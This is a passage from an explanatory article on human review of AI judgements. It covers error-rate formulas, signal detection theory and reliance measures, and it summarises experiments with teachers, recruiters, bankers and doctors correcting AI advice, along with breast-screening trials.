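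Medical screening for rare conditions has the same problem. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Similarly, only 10 of the teacher's 59 changes to the better software's results were right.

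In practice, c and f may change when the software improves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite research in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI. A teacher who hears that the new software is 98% accurate may change fewer results, which would lower f but probably also c. A teacher who still caught half of the errors would have to spoil no more than about 1% of the correct results to reduce errors overall, and this limit shrinks as the software becomes more accurate.

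### The formula applied to used-car prices

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, each participant judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants could improve on its advice only if they were more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice.

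They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. To get f and c, these figures have to be divided by the share of trials in which the advice was correct or wrong:

f = 20.8 / 75 = 27.7%

c = 9.7 / 25 = 38.8%

The ratio is 1.4, less than half of what they needed. The formula gives an error rate of 0.25 × 0.612 + 0.75 × 0.277, or 36.1%, so people were right 63.9% of the time. This matches the average for the study's four groups, whose accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. Someone who accepted all the advice could expect to be right 75% of the time.

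The least accurate group saw only the AI's overall advice. The most accurate group also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. With more detail, people accepted more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Per 100 cars, the most accurate group spoiled 17.0 correct judgements, compared with 24.2 in the least accurate group, but it also corrected only 8.9 errors, compared with 10.9. Its catch rate was 35.4%, compared with 43.8%.

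Following advice more often can raise accuracy even if people choose at random which advice to follow. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. People who follow a random 70% of its yes-or-no recommendations and reverse the rest will be right 58% of the time on average. If they follow 90%, this rises to 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at reliance and accuracy together, because an increase in accuracy alone doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

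The participants were ordinary car buyers who received a fixed fee and no feedback on their answers. Trained reviewers may do better, but they would have to do much better to improve on this AI.

### When some errors are worse than others

The formula so far counts every error equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy. Let K be the number of needless biopsies that together do as much harm as one missed cancer. For scans that the AI calls clear, review reduces total harm if:

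c / f > (1 − e) / (e × K)

Suppose an AI clears 1,000 scans, 10 of which show cancer. A doctor who reviews them catches 5 of the cancers but also sends 5% of the healthy patients, about 50 people, for an unnecessary biopsy. If each missed cancer and each unnecessary biopsy counts as one error, the review raises the total from 10 to about 55.

If K is 50, however, the doctor needs a ratio of only about 2 instead of 99, and the doctor's actual ratio is 10. The review then reduces the harm from the equivalent of 500 needless biopsies to about 300. If K is only 5, the doctor needs a ratio of about 20, so the same review does more harm than good. People who agree on every error rate can therefore disagree about whether the review is worthwhile, because they choose different values of K.

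When the AI flags a scan as suspicious, overriding it means cancelling a biopsy, so a wrong override is now more harmful than a failure to override. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and only 10 show cancer. A doctor who clears half of the 90 healthy patients and one of the 10 with cancer removes 45 errors and adds one. But if K is 50, missing that one cancer does slightly more harm than the 45 biopsies would have. A hospital therefore needs separate catch and wrong-override rates for the scans its AI clears and the scans it flags.

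### Ability to discriminate and willingness to override

A reviewer may catch few errors because they can't recognise them or because they rarely act on their doubts. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to separate these explanations. The theory describes how people distinguish a signal, here an AI error, from background noise. Sensitivity is how well reviewers can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one when they see some evidence of it.

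In the standard model, each AI judgement causes the reviewer some amount of doubt. Wrong judgements cause more doubt on average, but there is overlap, because some correct marks look odd and some wrong ones look plausible. The reviewer overrides whenever the doubt exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average doubt for wrong judgements and for correct ones, in standard deviations:

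d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the teacher with a catch rate of 50% and a wrong-override rate of 5%, d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. The table shows what happens if this teacher changes only the threshold, and how a more discerning colleague with a d′ of 3 would do.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors left if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases | Errors left if the AI is wrong in 2% of cases |
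|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, overrides readily | 80% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Same teacher, moderate | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Same teacher, cautious | 30% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Same teacher, very cautious | 6% | 0.07% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| More discerning colleague | 58% | 0.26% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, the cautious threshold is the best one for this teacher. If it is wrong in only 2%, the teacher should hardly ever override it, and even then the error rate falls only from 2% to 1.9%. Telling the teacher to be more suspicious would raise the catch rate but also spoil many more correct results. To catch more errors without spoiling more correct results, the teacher needs a higher d′, for instance through training or better evidence.

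Final accuracy doesn't reveal which threshold a reviewer is using. With the less accurate software, the moderate and very cautious thresholds both leave about 95 errors in 1,000 essays. The teacher misses 50 errors and adds 45 at the moderate threshold, but misses 94 and adds about one at the very cautious threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two AI systems can lead to equally accurate decisions but very different patterns of error.

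The best threshold also depends on the AI's answer. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), an ideal reviewer uses two thresholds, one for each of the system's possible answers. A doctor should need less evidence of their own to diagnose cancer if an accurate AI has flagged the scan than if the AI has cleared it.

In the used-car experiment, the overall rates give a d′ of only about 0.3. With so little ability to spot errors, the participants' best strategy would have been to accept almost all the advice. They would then have been about as accurate as the AI, so having them review its advice would have served no purpose.

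The threshold can also shift while the reviewer still catches nearly all the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models as reviewers. They checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence that exposed a wrong recommendation. Overall, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checks supposedly behind them, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A test that counted only missed errors would not have detected this change. Two of the five models barely changed.

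### Measures of appropriate reliance

The simplest measure is how often people follow the AI, but like the clerk's approval rate, it can be the same at very different levels of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two thirds of the recommendations from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

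Other measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they give up a wrong first answer when the advice is right. Both are 100% for someone who relies on the AI perfectly.

Suppose software gets 20 of 100 essays wrong. The teacher's first answer is right on 12 of those 20, and the teacher sticks to it on 9. Relative self-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%, but the catch rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. They differ because relative self-reliance leaves out the eight essays on which the teacher made the same mistake as the software. When the two agree, we can't tell whether the teacher relied on the advice. The catch rate includes these essays, since the eight students still get a wrong result.

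These measures are useful for studying how advice changes people's minds, but they don't fit a workflow in which the teacher sees the software's answer from the start. The catch rate and wrong-override rate require only the AI's answer, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on how each case turned out, whereas people have to decide on probabilities. If the software is 95% likely to be right about an essay and the teacher only 60%, the teacher can reasonably follow the software, even if it turns out to be wrong.

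Their alternative splits the loss from poor decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. They measure both against an ideal decision-maker who chooses as well as possible between the person's answer and the AI's.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment with law school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that people relied too much on the AI when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. Simply urging those participants to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good.

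Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but researchers haven't settled on a standard set of measures, so the results are hard to compare. Twenty of the studies used novices, so their findings may not apply to experienced markers or doctors.

### Two standards of success

A reviewed system can be compared with the AI alone or with a person working without the AI. If the system makes fewer errors than the AI alone, adding the reviewer has reduced errors. The condition for c / f is a test of this. If the system makes no more errors than the unaided person, adding the AI has not increased errors. A system can pass either test and fail the other.

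| | Software alone | Teacher alone | Teacher reviewing the software | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the unaided person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 80% correct | 70% correct | 76% correct | No | Yes |
| School B | 60% correct | 80% correct | 70% correct | Yes | No |

In School A, the teacher and the software together make fewer errors than the teacher alone, but more than the software alone. In School B, they make fewer errors than the software alone, but more than the teacher alone.

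An experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews produced the same pattern as School A. According to Berger and colleagues, unaided people were right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People did better when they saw the AI's answer, but Guo and colleagues' reanalysis shows that they still did worse than the AI alone. They had little chance to improve on the AI in this experiment, because even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their unaided answers to the AI's.

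Researchers often call success "complementarity", but they define it differently. Schoeffer and colleagues require the final decisions to be better than the AI's alone. Guo and colleagues require them to be better than those of the person or the AI, whichever is better alone. Human-AI combinations failed this standard on average in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, and both schools in the table would fail it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". This is closest to requiring that the reviewer improve on the AI alone, although it also covers fairness and accountability.

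The right comparison depends on what the school would otherwise do. If it now marks by hand and is considering software, it should first check that reviewed marks would be no worse than the teachers' own. If it already uses the software and is deciding whether to pay for review, it should compare the reviewed marks with the software's. School A could reduce errors by dropping the review, but it might still keep a teacher to hear appeals or consider circumstances the software doesn't take into account. Used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment did worse than the AI alone. The experiment had no group that judged the cars without the AI's advice, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

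## Do people correct wrong AI judgements in experiments?

People who review an AI's advice often do worse than the AI alone, as the used-car buyers did in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

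The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, with a correction for a slight upward bias. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23. Suppose marking software gets 80 essays in 100 right, teachers alone get fewer, and the standard deviation is 10 essays. A g of −0.23 would mean that teachers using the software get about 78 right, so the school would do slightly better to use the software's marks unchanged.

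People working with AI did better than people alone, by g = +0.64, or about six more essays on the same scale. That gain may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### Who is better at the task?

Results differed widely between experiments, and the kind of task accounts for some of the variation. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27, compared with +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The difference is significant, although the figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

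Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can divide a creative task, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then decided the same question. Reviewing an AI's mark of 5 is a task of this kind.

Whether people were better than the AI to begin with mattered even more. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, so on balance they made a better AI's results worse.

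One set of experiments shows the contrast well because it kept the screen, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird images wrong, and 10 were still wrong after people had decided, so people corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors (63%). With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 per 100, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

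Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst on the tasks an organisation has most reason to automate, which are those where the software is better than its staff. People lowered performance on average on such tasks in the experiments. The experiments also predate most current AI models, so AI is probably better than people at more tasks now.

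Even then, Vaccaro and colleagues note, a person may be worth including to prevent rare but very costly errors.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this picture is too pessimistic. They went back to the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and that only 10 studies told participants which answers were right. Without that feedback, a teacher who reviews 30 marks can't discover that the software is reliable on long essays and poor on short ones.

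The effect of combining humans and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was g = +0.12 in studies with feedback and g = −0.17 in studies without it. Neither effect is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative.

The contrast was stronger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. There, g was +0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. People may need to see how often a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong answer before they can use explanations well. But the positive figure comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

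None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded each decision in order. They found that people learned to go along with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals about it. Going along with it improves accuracy, but not necessarily the catch rate.

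It is also doubtful whether real reviewers get the feedback these experiments lacked. Feedback teaches people most when it is accurate and prompt. A teacher who approves a wrong 5 usually never finds out. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Experiments without feedback may therefore resemble everyday reviewing quite closely. The reanalysis gives organisations a reason to provide reviewers with feedback, but little reason to expect good results without it.

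The supplement to the reanalysis shows that the evidence is narrow. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 came from single sessions. Only two came from experiments in which the system acted unless a person vetoed it, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about that form of oversight.

### Teachers with the answers in front of them

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a case very close to that of the teacher and the wrong 5. They surveyed 1,339 working teachers in Greece online. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing whether each of the five parts of the answer was right or wrong.

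About half of the teachers saw work with four parts right, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh. The others saw work with only one part right, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

The researchers' main outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either case.

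| Mark on the work | Supposed marker | Average gap after review | Share of the 3-point error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for work worth 8 | Colleague | 1.39 | 46% |
| 5 for work worth 8 | AI | 1.59 | 53% |
| 5 for work worth 2 | Colleague | 1.94 | 65% |
| 5 for work worth 2 | AI | 1.82 | 61% |

When the score of 5 was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had made it. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, Goulas et al. estimated the difference at 0.302 points, or 22% of the 1.386-point gap when the score was labelled as a colleague's. The unadjusted difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%.

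When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger, so the label could still have an effect as big as the one for harsh marks.

The remaining errors were much larger than the effect of the label. Even when teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, they left nearly half of the error uncorrected on average. The problem is therefore only partly about AI, because it also comes from the difficulty of reviewing anyone's mark.

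These percentages show how much of the error teachers corrected on average, not how many teachers caught it. An average gap of 1.39 could mean that every teacher raised the 5 to about 6.6, or that 54% of them gave the full 8 and the rest changed nothing. The experiment also had no group that marked the same work without seeing the 5. Some teachers might have given the weak answer more than 2 anyway, perhaps to reward effort, and that would look like an uncorrected error. Since every mark the teachers saw was wrong, the study can't show how often they would change a correct mark to a wrong one.

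The list of right and wrong parts made the errors easy to find, so Goulas and colleagues interpret the effect of the label as reluctance to override the AI rather than an inability to spot errors. But some teachers may not have read carefully. Half of the teachers finished the whole survey in about seven minutes or less, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### Why did the AI label matter?

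After giving their mark, the teachers rated the supposed marker's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the teachers' marks came from changing their opinion of the marker.

The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two opinions overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately. They suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because its harshness makes it look competent, and that teachers think less of a lenient AI and so correct it more strictly.

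There are good reasons to doubt this account. The teachers rated the marker after choosing their own mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have given a high rating to justify that choice. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. Admiration for the AI's ability therefore can't easily explain why they deferred to it more.

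In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou acknowledges the contradiction and says that teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues describe the mediation results as only suggestive. They propose testing the explanation properly by changing what teachers know about the AI, for example by showing them different accuracy records.

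The label had a larger estimated effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The study compared the two labels within each group, which is not enough to support the conclusion in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that young, highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Younger teachers may just have been more willing to correct a colleague. Some of the differences between groups are also too uncertain to rely on.

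The contrast between harsh and lenient marks also needs to be replicated. The public entry for the study's preregistration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a comparison between a human and an AI marker, with 300 teachers in each group. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks, although part of the registration isn't public.

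### Recruiters and bankers with discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct an AI that favoured applicants of a particular gender or nationality.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already added up numbers for five minutes and, in a game, received a loan and chosen how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

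Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with grades from one of the models. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. The researchers warned professionals who received the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one and rated both as equally fair. But they didn't follow either closely. Even when a model gave its strongest recommendation, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice, and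 say they did not observe automation bias.

Even this weak influence changed which candidates the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, it turned into a bias against women, most noticeably among male professionals, and Italians also became less likely to be chosen. Suppose a model recommends the man in each of 100 pairs, and reviewers who would otherwise choose men and women equally often follow it 55 times. They hire 55 men and 45 women, a difference that would be hard to notice in a dozen decisions.

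Human review didn't remove the generic model's bias, and reviewers added their own bias when they used the fair model. German professionals still disadvantaged Italians, even though the fair model ignored nationality. Across the experiment, people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic model chose borrowers who repaid an average of 110 units on a loan of 100, about the same as bankers without AI. The borrowers the model recommended had repaid 120. Recruiters with the generic model chose people who had done 60 sums, compared with 65 for the people it recommended. The models' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

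The generic model also made more profitable recommendations than the fair one, so participants could earn more by following discriminatory advice. Recruiters can face the same conflict between profit and fairness at work. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed little willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

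The Greek teachers stayed too close to a wrong mark, while the recruiters and bankers mostly ignored advice that would have earned them more. This may be partly because the groups had different information. The teachers could work out the right mark from the list. The recruiters and bankers had little basis for judging who was good at sums or likely to repay, and without AI they chose no better than chance. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, so their overrides were bound to be poor.

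### From an online task to a real job

Experiments like these are good at showing causes. Goulas and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the label is the most likely reason for the difference between groups reviewing the same harsh mark. The experiments also disprove the common assumption that professionals always correct an obvious error when the evidence is on the screen. If they did, the average gap in the teacher experiment would have been close to zero.

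We can't infer from these experiments how often staff at a particular school or bank would catch the AI's mistakes. The participants were professionals, but they hadn't been trained to review the AI system and had no experience of its usual mistakes. The teachers' marks had no effect on any student. The bankers and recruiters had a few euros at stake for themselves and their applicants, but no rejected applicant could complain to the banker's or recruiter's manager.

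It is hard to predict which way real conditions would change the results. A teacher who has to defend a mark to a student might check it more carefully, and could ask a colleague about a doubtful essay. But that teacher may also have 90 essays to review instead of one, and no list showing which parts are right. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people either rely on AI more or judge more independently.

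One decision also can't show how a reviewer's checking changes over time. A teacher who finds a serious error on Monday might check the software much more carefully for the rest of the week. The same teacher might stop reading the essays after approving 200 marks without finding anything wrong.

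## Do doctors catch the errors of diagnostic AI?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students each made 40 decisions while the AI advising them got steadily worse. The Greek teachers had each reviewed only one mark.

Participants listened to recorded heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal, where abnormal mostly meant having a murmur. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

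With the AI's help, participants got 81% of the first block right, worse than the AI's 90%. Even if nobody caught the AI's single error, they must have misjudged almost one in ten of the recordings it had classified correctly. In the second, third and fourth blocks, when the AI performed badly, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. Their accuracy in the last block was 58%.

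Because every AI answer in the last block was wrong, the 58% is also the catch rate. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing (a design that makes people think for themselves). That group caught 52% of the errors in the last block, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first, although the researchers had expected the design to help. The first answers of the group that judged alone had not become significantly less accurate over the session, so some participants must have dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

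Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a change. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI.

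Deferring to the AI can be reasonable on a single recording. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right eight times as often (0.96 × 0.25 against 0.04 × 0.75). But they should disagree on fewer than three recordings in ten, whereas if the AI were always wrong, they would disagree on seven or eight. The doctor could detect the malfunction by counting disagreements, but could easily overlook it when considering each case separately.

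The experiment has several limits. Only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians, and 18 were still students. The figures for unaided accuracy come from 24 people. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Participants had no patient to examine. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a drop to 0% accuracy, and Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness and time pressure to make them harder to catch.

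### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

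| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall if 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column gives the catch rates. The last column combines the two rates for a set like the one in the experiment, where somebody who copied every suggestion would be right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists would do about as well. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

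The 80% and 20% figures in the table come from different mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues reported no unaided readings, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been hard to read anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, adds that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how often they follow it in routine screening.

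A later experiment, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, made the missing comparison. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Working alone, the readers found a median of 71% of these cancers, but with the AI they made more omission errors and found only 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less closely with the AI.

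The same readers handled false alarms better with the AI than without it. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% on their own. The tool gave each flag a score, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. The AI also flagged the image, but with scores of only 10% to 35%, and just two readers marked it when using the AI.

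False alarms can mislead less experienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

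### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested how much harm this does. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

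Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the altered-advice group. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the altered-advice group was also right 90.5% of the time on those three, it was right about 62% of the time on the others, almost 30 points lower.

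NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so that 62% isn't quite a catch rate. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to AI errors.

Sound advice from a language model can help doctors a great deal. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, physicians with access to a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial of 50 physicians, found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4. Physicians scored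 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Doctors in these trials therefore accepted some wrong advice and failed to benefit from much of the right advice.

### How radiologists combine two opinions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in a much larger experiment. They hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probability for each disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

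The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve because gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident, particularly that a disease was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists when they were unsure but made them less accurate when they were confident.

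Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 70%, and the AI also reports 70%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, to get about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, this counts the shadow twice, and the probability is still 70%.

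Even a perfect combination of the two opinions would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was a 2019 model, so with current systems radiologists might have even less to add from the image, though they could still add knowledge of the patient.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis from the same project, shows how an average can hide serious errors. It measured how far 140 radiologists' estimates were from the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the correct figure, its help reduced their error by an average of 0.68 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, its help increased their error by 16.8 points.

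The harm from an extreme AI error was about 25 times the benefit from an accurate prediction. But the dataset had 371 readings with extreme errors and 176,130 with accurate predictions, so pooling the two groups would lower the average benefit only from 0.68 to 0.64 points. Yu and colleagues also found that years of experience did not predict who benefited from the AI. This doesn't contradict the mammography results, because a doctor can be good at catching the AI's rare errors and still gain little from its usual advice.

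### Trials in which AI helped find more disease

The strongest evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose results Sánchez reports, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
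| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found more cancers without more false alarms and reduced the reading workload by 44%. These results come from a real screening programme in which the decisions affected patients, so they are much better evidence about the overall benefit of AI than any of the laboratory experiments.

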